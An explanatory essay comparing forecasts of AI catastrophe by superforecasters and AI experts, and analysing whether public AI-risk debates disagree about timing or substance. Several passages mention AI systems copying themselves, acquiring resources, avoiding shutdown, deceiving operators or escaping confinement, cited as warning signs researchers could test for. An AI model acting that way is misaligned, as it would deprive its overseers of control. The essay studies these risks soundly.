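Forecasters disagree less about AI risk in relative terms the further ahead they look, but the gap in percentage points between superforecasters and AI experts keeps growing until at least 2100. The gap shrank in a small study that looked a thousand years ahead, but that study also counted outcomes much milder than extinction.

### The same dates for everyone

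The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. All gave probabilities for the same years, so they couldn't disagree merely because they had different periods in mind.

In the tournament, a catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The institute's summary, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), gives a median of 20% among experts and 9% among superforecasters for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. The two groups were further apart on AI. These are the median probabilities that AI causes a catastrophe, from superforecasters and from the experts who specialise in AI:

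| By | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 | 0.3 |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 | 9.9 |

The ratio falls from 35 to about 6, while the gap grows from a third of a percentage point to almost ten points. The ratio for 2030 deserves little weight because both probabilities are tiny. If the median superforecaster had said one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, the ratio would have been 3.5, and hardly anyone would have acted differently. The gap in points matters more for deciding how much to spend on prevention, because it determines the difference in how many deaths the two groups expect on average.

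The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' median estimates widens between 2050 and 2100, as the experts' rises by 7 points and the superforecasters' by 1.4. If the two groups disagreed only about timing, the superforecasters' estimate would catch up at later dates.

The numbers also don't fit a simple delay, in which superforecasters expect the same dangers as the experts but a fixed number of years later. If we draw a straight line between the experts' answers for 2030 and 2050, their estimate reaches 0.73% in about 2032 and 2.13% in about 2038. Superforecasters reach those levels in 2050 and 2100, which would put them about 18 years behind at the lower level and 62 years behind at the higher one.

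Disagreement about AGI looks much more like a dispute about timing. Forecasters in the tournament estimated the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030, 2050 and 2100 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave 1%, 20.5% and 75%, while AI experts gave 9%, 46% and 87%. The gap was widest for 2050, at about 25 percentage points, and about half that for 2100.

Dividing a group's chance of catastrophe by its chance of AGI gives a rough measure of how dangerous it thinks AGI would be. For 2100, this comes to 2.8% for superforecasters and 13.8% for AI experts. The ratio between the groups' risk estimates is then the product of two smaller ratios:

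| By | Ratio for the chance of AGI | Ratio for the danger if AGI exists | Ratio for catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 9 | 3.9 | 35 |
| 2050 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 6.8 |
| 2100 | 1.2 | 4.8 | 5.6 |

Most of the disagreement about 2030 is over whether AGI will exist by then, while nearly all of the disagreement about 2100 is over what AGI would do. The calculation is crude, because only five AI experts answered the AGI question and because AI might cause a catastrophe without being AGI. But only a very large error would change the result for 2100, since the two groups' probabilities of AGI by then are so close.

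The experts may also have been unusually worried. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. This might explain the gap, but not why it grows between 2050 and 2100.

### Were the more accurate forecasters more worried?

The tournament's early results did not show which group to trust about 2100. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, while experts had given them 24.6%. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which superforecasters had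 given a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

These misses are evidence against the superforecasters' later dates for AI. But experts did worse than superforecasters on some green technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. A group that expects every technology to advance quickly will appear accurate about AI but not about hydrogen. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate.

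The institute also checked whether the more accurate individuals gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. The scores so far therefore give little reason to believe the superforecasters' 2% because of their record, or the experts' 12% because they were less wrong about benchmarks. Three years of results are also better evidence about the speed of AI progress than about how dangerous AGI would be, which is where the groups differ most over the longer term.

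### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the institute brought the two sides together again for an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the study, which also appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and Karger, 2025).

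The team chose 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%. It also chose 11 "concerned" participants, AI safety researchers and generalists with knowledge of AI, whom it expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the charity that funded the study, recommended many of the concerned participants.

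For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each skeptic had a video call with a concerned participant in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse, starting before 2100, that kept the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

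The debate contributed little even to this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Everyone had the same date and the same detailed definition, so the dispute wasn't just about words. In a survey at the end, each group described the other's arguments much as the other group did.

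### A wider set of outcomes, then a longer period

One participant suggested also asking about milder outcomes and later centuries. The team took up the idea and asked about six bad outcomes. Three were forms of extinction: through human misuse of AI, through an AI's own intent, or by accident. Another was the loss of more than half the world's population. The last two were a fall in typical well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale, either because people used AI to cause harm or because AI lowered it without anyone directing it to. These were the median probabilities that at least one of the six would happen:

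| Period | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

Over this longer period, the skeptics' estimates do come close to the concerned group's. The skeptics expect most of the danger after 2100, while the concerned group expects nearly all of it before then, much as Ana in the earlier example thought the danger would end within 20 years. Someone who saw only the bottom row would miss this difference and think the groups nearly agreed.

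But the questions behind that row differ from the original one in two ways, because they cover more outcomes as well as more time. Taking the changes one at a time shows that they had different effects:

| Outcome | By | Skeptics | Concerned | Ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | about 170 | 20 |
| Over 60% of people die within five years | 2100 | 1% | 32% | 32 | 31 |
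| Any of the six bad outcomes | 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 | 27 |
| Any of the six bad outcomes | 3023 | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 |

Widening the set of outcomes reduced the ratio from about 170 to 4.6, and lengthening the period then reduced it to 1.3. In percentage points, however, widening the outcomes increased the gap, and only lengthening the period reduced it.

The team didn't ask about existential catastrophe over a thousand years, so we can't tell whether more time alone would bring the groups together on extinction. The two groups' answers for 2100 suggest it might not, because the skeptics were mostly thinking of falls in well-being, perhaps under permanent surveillance, while the concerned group was mostly thinking of extinction. The skeptics' medians add up to less than 0.1% for the three forms of extinction and 6.5% for the two falls in well-being. The concerned group's medians add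 up to 15.5% and 3%.

If those proportions stayed the same after 2100, the skeptics' 30% over a thousand years would include only about a 0.2% chance of extinction, and the concerned group's 40% would include about 26%. The two groups would then nearly agree only because very different outcomes were put in one category. The proportions probably wouldn't stay the same, because several skeptics expected AI capable of killing everyone to arrive eventually, but not this century. One said their view would be "substantially different" for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. The missing question would have measured the size of that difference.

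### How much weight can the thousand-year figures bear?

The skeptics' medians for the three periods add up to about 40%, yet their median for the whole thousand years is 30%. Both can be correct, because medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the whole. Suppose three forecasters each expect a total risk of 20%, split evenly between two of three periods, and each assigns 0% to a different period. The median for every period is 10%, so the medians add up to 30%, though nobody expects more than 20%. In the study, the gap over a thousand years is ten percentage points if we use the direct answers and almost nothing if we add up the medians for each period.

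The two groups didn't fully agree even in their direct answers. The skeptics' median estimate of the chance of avoiding all six outcomes for a thousand years was 70%, and at least three-quarters of the concerned group gave a lower figure.

Each side had 11 people, so a few different recruits could have moved the medians considerably. The team also chose the participants because they disagreed about 2100. The study can therefore show how two opposed camps distribute their worries over time, but not how large the gap is among forecasters in general.

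It's also unclear how much anyone can know about the year 3000. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that most evidence on human forecasting covers periods of up to two years. A forecaster with no idea what will happen over the next thousand years might well say something like 30%. If both groups did this, their answers converged because both were guessing.

### When will AI matter more than humans?

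The team also asked participants by what year, if ever, they expected AI to replace humans as the main influence on the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never", which the team takes to mean that they thought displacement less than 50% likely ever to happen. For them, the dispute is about whether displacement happens at all, although the gap of 405 years makes the disagreement look like one about timing. The "never" answers also make the median sensitive to a few responses. One other skeptic gave no answer, so if "never" counts as later than any year, the median falls between the fifth and sixth of only seven dates. If three of the seven skeptics who gave dates had answered "never" instead, the median would have been "never" too.

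The groups did agree about an earlier milestone. Skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. So the median skeptic expected humans to stay in charge for centuries after such AI arrived.

In follow-up calls and written comments, skeptics gave several reasons. The remaining 5% of domains might include many of the most important tasks. AI could also be slow to gain the physical abilities it would need to control resources. And people might build powerful AI but not use it widely, because of its cost or by choice. Skeptics put the chance of this last outcome by 2100 at 20%, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

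Displacement isn't the same as catastrophe, and some participants said they wouldn't necessarily mind it. Some skeptics expected humans and AI to merge gradually, which would make it hard to say who had displaced whom. The two dates therefore reflect how fast each group expects AI to gain influence more than when each expects disaster.

### Why no question about 2030 could settle it

The participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, questions whose answers would change what one or both sides believe. They and the team came up with about 250 ideas, and participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent longer forecasting a few. For each, they estimated how likely the event was to happen by 2030 and how their estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe would change if it did.

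The question that most reduced the disagreement between the groups was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with the pair in the middle of their ranking, a skeptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael. Blake gave a 0.2% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 and Yael gave 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points.

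If METR finds such abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% while Blake's would barely move, leaving them about 30 points apart. If it doesn't, Yael's would fall to 19.4%, leaving a gap of about 19 points. Blake put the chance of such a finding at 15% and Yael put it at 31.5%, which the team combined into 22%. Weighted by that combined probability, the two gaps average about 21.7 points. The team, which measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale, reports 21.48. On its figures, the best question would narrow the 22.7-point gap by an expected 1.2 points, mainly because Yael's estimate would fall if METR didn't find such abilities.

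Arithmetic partly explains why the effect is so small. A forecaster who puts a risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% forecast already accounts for the full 0.1%. One skeptic had said there was about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards. During a call, they realised this meant the forecast was already too low, and multiplied it by ten.

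A question that closes in 2030 also can't show which group's median year for AI displacing humans is nearer the truth, because both years, 2045 and 2450, come later. If humans were still clearly in charge in 2060, that would be much stronger evidence against the concerned group's timing than anything that fails to happen by 2030.

Some answers would widen the disagreement between the groups. Suppose that by 2030 several leading researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals people intend, halved their own estimates of the risk. The median concerned participant would lower their estimate from 25% to 6%. The median skeptic wouldn't change theirs, having never given those researchers' opinions much weight. But the concerned group thought the researchers were only 20% likely to do this, and would become slightly more worried if they didn't, so on average the disagreement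 would grow.

Agreeing on the pace of change wouldn't necessarily reduce disagreement about risk either. The team asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, several times faster than it normally does. The median forecast was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among skeptics, and every skeptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. Yet ten of the 22 participants said such growth would raise their estimate of existential risk, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference.

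Two concerned participants reached nearly opposite conclusions about how fast growth by 2070 would affect the risk. Vincent would put the risk at 60% with that growth and 14% without it, because AI that useful would probably also be powerful enough to be dangerous. Stella would put it at 1% with the growth and 20% without it. The question excluded growth produced by AI outside human control, so she reasoned that a boom would show people had learned to control very capable systems. A skeptic who came to expect fast growth by 2070 would still have to decide whether Vincent or Stella was right.

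### Which of their reasons were about time?

Some skeptics argued that 2100 was too soon. They thought AI would need much better robots before it could threaten everyone, and that companies and governments would take decades to adopt it. Blake thought people could probably build AI capable of developing extinction-level technology eventually, but probably not in the next 77 years. He also asked why an immortal machine that wanted humans gone would hurry when it could sterilise them slowly. A moderator replied that a machine trying to use as many resources as possible might rush, because the expansion of the universe is moving resources out of reach.

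Given these arguments, the skeptics' estimates should rise at later dates, as their answers about the six bad outcomes did. Other arguments apply equally in any century, so moving the date to 2200 doesn't make them more plausible. Skeptics doubted that an AI would want to kill everyone, because extinction would serve only a small share of its possible goals. The concerned group replied that almost any goal gives an AI reason to gather resources and remove threats, and that humans use resources and pose a threat.

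The groups also started from different assumptions about which outcome needs explaining. Skeptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and multiplied the probabilities of the steps to get a small number, while members of the concerned group said that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive, and got a small chance of survival in the same way. Skeptics looked to history, in which the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group looked to what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. A deadline affects the skeptics' calculation more, because every step takes time and all of them have to happen before 2100.

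### When the dates match

By 2026, superforecasters no longer expected AGI later than experts did. The evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed regularly since mid-2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 277 experts (63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks), 58 superforecasters and about a thousand members of the public.

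The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's estimates, made in April and May 2026, of when AGI would exist. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The question counts as settled only if more than half the panel agrees that such a system exists.

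Experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't, these forecasts imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 for the experts and slightly more for the superforecasters. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given about half that chance by 2050, though for a different definition of AGI.

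The three-year gap between the groups is small compared with the uncertainty within them. Experts put a 25% chance on AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance on AGI by 2065, again assuming that it comes this century. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that across all the panel's early questions, about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

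Superforecasters haven't always expected faster AI progress than experts. In an earlier wave, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that the two groups mostly forecast similar progress, but experts tended to expect more when the groups differed.

If different time horizons caused the disagreement about risk, forecasters given the same date should agree. For moderate harm, they roughly do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts from May and June of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters put the chance by 2050 at 70% and experts at 62%. But in 2023, skeptics and concerned participants were also closest on the milder outcomes and furthest apart on extinction, so agreement about an event with 50 deaths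 is little evidence about the main dispute.

Like the 2022 tournament, the panel also forecast how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within a five-year period. The institute's summary gives only the experts' median forecasts, so it doesn't show whether they still disagree with superforecasters on this question. The panel's experts are a different group from the tournament's, with many more economists and policy researchers. Their agreement with superforecasters about AGI could mean that superforecasters have changed their minds, that the institute asked less worried experts, or both. To find out, the institute would have to question the tournament's AI experts again.

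The experts' forecasts show how expectations about the speed of AI progress can affect estimates of risk. The experts gave one set of probabilities assuming that AI progresses slowly until 2030 and remains a capable assistant, and another assuming that by then it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio | Gap in points |
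|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 | 0.9 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 | 4 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 | 8 |

Different expectations about the speed of AI progress don't appear to explain most of the disagreement between superforecasters and AI experts. In 2022, the two groups put the risk by 2100 at 2% and 12%, close to the medians of 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress. But superforecasters gave a 1% chance of AGI by 2030 and AI experts gave 9%. If we treat those as their chances of rapid progress, and assume that progress is otherwise slow, the medians imply risks of 2.1% and 2.7% by 2100, a gap of 0.6 percentage points rather than 10.

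The gap in forecast risk between the fast and slow scenarios doubles between 2050 and 2100. If faster progress only brought the same danger forward, the slow scenario would have most of the century to catch up. Some of the danger under slow progress may fall after 2100, but the forecasters' written reasons suggest another explanation. Both optimists and pessimists said that rapid progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. On that view, two people who otherwise agree but expect powerful AI at different times have good reason to disagree about whether it will end in catastrophe.

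## In public debates, are the two sides talking about the same period?

The two sides are often talking about different periods, though this explains only part of their disagreement. The forecasters in the last section all answered for years the organisers had set, but speakers in a public debate usually choose their own period and rarely state it.

Stating dates would have removed most of the contradiction from one of four well-known exchanges between 2016 and 2025, some from another, and little or none from the other two. A selection of well-known exchanges, in most of which the speakers talked about time, can show that people confuse periods in public, but not how often.

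### Two headlines from one survey

In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, had one question sent to 193 fellows of AAAI, an American association of AI researchers. He quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when we would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the answers of the 80 who replied:

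| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni wrote up the results that September in *MIT Technology Review*, under a headline denying that experts think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. He counted anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", which is where 74 of the 80 respondents had put superintelligence.

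Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, added up the same answers differently in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni could as easily have announced that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable, because 60 of the 80 expected it eventually. Both his total and theirs include the 54 people who answered "in more than 25 years", among them Russell, who was worried about the risk.

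Etzioni couldn't tell how many of the other 53 were worried, because he hadn't asked whether superintelligence would be dangerous. Bostrom had asked a similar group, the 100 most cited AI researchers. According to Dafoe and Russell, more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. That result doesn't fit Etzioni's headline, but it doesn't show that most of them feared extinction, since "on balance bad" covers much milder outcomes.

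Adding dates removes most of the contradiction. Few of these experts expected superintelligence before 2041, and most expected it eventually. Etzioni and his critics could have agreed on that and still disagreed about whether a danger more than 25 years away deserves attention now. Dafoe and Russell thought it does, and said that by Etzioni's logic we should ignore climate change too. In his published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous insult to Bostrom and agreed that scientists should judge statements about AI risk by data, but he didn't discuss the 25 years again.

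The survey also doesn't show how far the 54 disagreed with each other, because "more than 25 years" has no upper limit. Someone who expected superintelligence in 2045 and someone who expected it in 2945 had to choose the same answer. The ten-year period ended in March 2026 without superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, but nobody had chosen that option, so this didn't show who was right.

### The Munk Debate

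On 22 June 2023, four AI researchers debated the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" in Toronto. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark spoke for it, and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute spoke against it (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*). The motion has no time frame, but the organisers hinted at one in their description of the recording, where they wrote that we could lose control of powerful AI "in some not-so-distant future" (Munk Debates, *Be it Resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat*, 2023).

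The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, had interviewed all four beforehand, and The Hub (2023) published the transcripts. Tegmark told him that many people expected superhuman intelligence within two years, or even one. Bengio didn't know when it would come but said that "whether it's three years or 30 years" people needed to start working on it. Mitchell said she couldn't possibly answer a question about AI 500 years from now. She then based her argument on AI systems "right now", which she said have no desires or agency of their own.

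Bengio agreed with Mitchell about the present, telling Griffiths that he didn't think GPT-4, the leading model of the time, was dangerous by itself. He would have struggled to defend a motion about AI in 2023, and Mitchell would have struggled to oppose one about the next 500 years, since she had said that nobody can know. To that extent they were answering different questions.

They did disagree about the decades in between. Bengio thought AI smarter than people could be a few years away, while Mitchell saw no evidence that AI would become capable and autonomous enough to replace people in "any near future". She also argued that societies are resilient because their institutions and technologies form layers that protect them against sudden shocks. That argument doesn't depend on the date, although a much more capable AI would be a harder test of that resilience.

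Stating dates would have done even less to reconcile LeCun with his opponents, because his were largely the same as theirs. On stage he said he thought human-level AI might be 5 to 20 years away. He did not expect it to come from language models like ChatGPT, which he called "intrinsically unsafe" and bet would disappear within five years, by June 2028. He opposed the motion because he thought that engineers would make AI safe, as they had made jet engines safe, and that nobody would build it if they couldn't make it safe.

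LeCun also told Griffiths that he thought his old friend Geoffrey Hinton had become alarmed because Hinton now expected human-level AI sooner. Hinton used to think it was 50 or 100 years away, and a few months earlier had come to think it might be 20. LeCun had a similar date in mind but wasn't worried, because he didn't believe that an intelligent system would want to dominate anyone.

The motion also didn't specify whether to assume that precautions would be taken, which may explain part of the disagreement between LeCun and Bengio. Suppose two people agree that the risk is 1% if engineers and governments work hard on safety and 30% if they don't. One expects the work to get done and votes against the motion. The other thinks it will get done only if people first admit the danger, and votes for it. They would see that they agree only if they stated their assumptions about precautions as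 well as the year they had in mind.

### Hotz and Yudkowsky argue about whether timing matters

In August 2023 the programmer George Hotz debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for two decades. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel moderated the debate, which had no formal motion.

Hotz raised timing within the first few minutes. Yudkowsky replied that predicting when abilities will arrive, and in what order, is much harder than predicting where they lead, but that he expected AGI within their lifetimes. Hotz soon returned to the subject, and Yudkowsky asked why it mattered. Hotz answered that timing determines when to shut AI down.

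Hotz seems to have expected a much later date. According to an automated summary of the video, Dwarkesh Podcast's *What Are the Risks of AI Superintelligence According to Hotz and Yudkowsky?* (2023), he predicted that superintelligence would arrive after his lifetime. He was 33, so that would mean the 2070s or later. The summary may be unreliable, since it also reports both men agreeing that arguments about the timeline are a distraction, which sounds like Yudkowsky but not like Hotz.

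The date mattered to Hotz because his optimism depended on it. Miessler, in *Thoughts Eliezer vs Hotz AI safety debate*, reconstructs his main argument as "We'll have time to adjust", because AI's intelligence won't explode quickly. On this view, if AI improves slowly, people can watch it become dangerous and stop in time. Yudkowsky thought the speed was irrelevant because a large enough gap between AI and humans would be deadly even if it opened gradually.

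One viewer agreed with Hotz that timing matters but not with how he used it. According to *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hotz argued that superintelligence must be many decades off because we don't know the timeline. If he did, that was a mistake, because someone who has no idea when something will happen should give some probability to the next ten years as well as to the next century.

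Hotz and Yudkowsky agreed about the extreme case. A commenter under *Summary of and thoughts on the Hotz Yudkowsky debate* quotes Hotz as saying that if we are talking about intelligences billions of times smarter than humanity, "yeah, we're in trouble". The debate therefore looks like a dispute about timing, in which both expect the same danger but one expects it decades later.

But near the end, Hotz said they had reached the whole crux. He believed that superintelligent AIs would never be able to trust one another, so they would fight among themselves forever and could not unite against humans. Yudkowsky thought they would have every reason to find a way to cooperate and would be clever enough to succeed. This disagreement did not depend on dates, so Hotz could have accepted Yudkowsky's dates and still rejected his conclusion.

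### A condition instead of a date

The thesis of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods at all like today's, everybody will die. Like Christiano's estimate, the thesis has a condition instead of a deadline, and it includes no estimate of how likely anyone is to build superintelligence by a given year.

Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that its argument depends on AI advancing so suddenly that people get only one chance to make it safe, and that the book doesn't show this will happen. Her objection was about how abrupt the change would be, not when it would come. Yudkowsky had already answered this point when he told Hotz that a gradual advance can be deadly too. Agreeing on a date would not have settled the disagreement, because neither side's argument depended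 on one.

The four exchanges compare as follows:

| Exchange | Did the question have a date? | Period the worried side had in mind | Period the other side had in mind | Would dates remove the contradiction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etzioni against Dafoe and Russell, 2016 | In the survey's answer options, but not in the headline | Any time, including after 2041 | About 25 years | Mostly. They would still disagree about whether to act early |
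| Munk Debate, 2023 | No | From a year or two (Tegmark) to perhaps 30 years (Bengio) | The present and near future (Mitchell), 5–20 years (LeCun) | Partly for Mitchell, hardly at all for LeCun |
| Hotz against Yudkowsky, 2023 | No | Undated, but probably within their lifetimes | Hotz's own lifetime | No. They expected different dates, and disagreed about whether AIs would cooperate |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and Collier's review, 2025 | No, it had a condition | Whenever someone builds superintelligence | No particular period | No. They disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance |

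### Why leave the date out?

A speaker may be confident that something will happen without knowing when. Geologists are sure that California will have another great earthquake but can't name the year. Bostrom took this position on AI. Dafoe and Russell point out that in the book Etzioni was attacking, Bostrom wrote that it was "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough was near, or that anyone could predict the date with any precision.

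Readers attributed a date to Bostrom anyway. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, opened its report on Etzioni's survey by asking whether you will live long enough for superintelligent AI to enslave you, and said Bostrom had often made headlines by predicting that you might. A few lines later, it quoted him comparing humanity to children playing with a bomb and adding, "We have little idea when the detonation will occur".

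A person can be confident that something will happen but unsure when. Suppose Carla thinks superintelligence has a constant 5% chance of arriving each year. She is then more than 99% sure that it will arrive within a century, but her 80% range for the date runs from about 2 years away to about 45. If she named a single year, she would probably be wrong by five years or more, and her critics would treat the error as evidence against her whole argument.

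Carla has good reason not to name a year, since she doesn't know it, but she can still give probabilities for several dates. Her beliefs imply a 40% chance within 10 years and a 92% chance within 50, and she could say so. Geologists do much the same when they publish the chance of a major earthquake within 30 years.

Critics object that nobody can test an undated claim. Marc Andreessen said on Lex Fridman's podcast that arguments for existential risk from AI lack testable hypotheses, a complaint that applies especially to undated claims. Suppose you think the chance of catastrophe in the next ten years is equally likely to be 50% or 5%. After ten years without a catastrophe, your confidence in the higher figure should fall from 50% to about 34%. If the forecaster had only said "eventually", you would learn almost nothing from ten such years, or even from fifty. Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis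 that building superintelligence would kill everyone is harder still to check, because nobody can refute it until someone builds superintelligence, and if it is true, nobody would survive to confirm it.

People who make such claims can reply that we can test the steps of the argument without waiting to see whether its conclusion comes true. On the same podcast, Yudkowsky said that the critical moment comes when an AI system can deceive its operators, talk its way out of confinement or get round security measures. Researchers can look for these abilities long before any catastrophe. If AI systems kept getting more capable without ever showing them, that would count against his argument.

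Etzioni came to a similar idea from the sceptical side. In a later article, he replaced his 25 years with a list of warning signs. The forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni* summarises them, and they include AI that formulates its own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and limited versions of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. He thought that by the time AI passed the full test, it would be too late for a warning. Yet by June 2023 Tegmark was saying that AI had already passed it, and an event can replace a date only if both sides will recognise it when it happens.

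Testing the steps is a good answer for a claim about what superintelligence would do, but it doesn't justify urgency. Someone who concludes that governments should act this year needs a further premise, either that the danger is close or that preparing for it takes a long time. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) relies on the second. It forecasts human-level machine intelligence later than AI scientists tended to, but argues that research should begin anyway because making it safe would take several decades. Bengio reasoned the same way when he told Griffiths that the world had spent decades doing little about climate change.

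When no date is given, speakers can also shift between periods without anyone noticing. Tegmark called superhuman AI "very imminent stuff" in his interview, though the motion he was defending didn't require it to be imminent. A listener who later concluded that it wasn't imminent might think she had refuted the motion. Sceptics do this too, with phrases such as "the near future" and "the foreseeable future", though Etzioni specified that he meant the next 25 years by "foreseeable future".

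### What eight years of podcast interviews add

Three researchers have compared far more arguments than anyone could read closely. Their study, which first appeared in December 2025 and has since been extended, covers nearly every episode of Fridman's podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Language models summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, broke it down into conclusions and their premises, and labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a value judgement or a definition. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their work and made the final decision.

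The researchers then paired every optimistic argument on a topic with every pessimistic one by a different guest. They first used the models to check whether one person could hold both conclusions, in which case the pair did not count as a disagreement. For the remaining pairs, the models identified the clashes between premises and the root clashes among them, meaning those that would remain even if the two speakers settled all the others.

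| Debate | Pairs compared | Pairs that really disagreed | Commonest kind of root clash | What the researchers think it turns on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 9,182 | 82% | Cause and effect (40%) | Whether AI's makers can foresee and control what it does |
| Jobs | 2,358 | 37% | Forecasts (48%) | Whether new jobs will replace lost ones, as in the past |
| Relationships | 1,030 | 26% | Cause and effect (42%) | Whether AI adds to human relationships or replaces them |

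On existential risk, forecasts made up another 26% of the root clashes but only 11% of the premises. Value judgements made up 11% of the clashes and definitions 4%. Guests who disagreed about extinction mostly disagreed about what AI will do and why, not about whether extinction would be bad.

This scheme has no separate category for timing. It groups disagreements over when AI will arrive with disagreements over what it will do once it is here, and counts both as disagreements about forecasts, so the 26% is not an estimate of how much of the dispute is about time. But the researchers also sort the arguments on existential risk under five questions, two of which involve timing: how quickly AI could become capable enough to be decisive, and whether precautions are premature or overdue.

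Ten guests argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, which was the most common reassuring argument. The researchers' summary of it concludes that an AI catastrophe "is not imminent or credible", which combines two different claims. A guest who thinks catastrophe isn't imminent could still agree with a pessimist who expects it in 2090, unless the guest also thinks it isn't credible. Only two guests made the separate argument that a distant or uncertain date makes the risk less urgent.

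In 18% of the pairs on existential risk, the two conclusions were compatible. Some of those speakers may have been thinking of different periods, but others were discussing different things, so the figure doesn't measure how often people were confused about time. The method could also miss such confusions. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they checked only what each guest had argued, not whether two guests contradicted each other.

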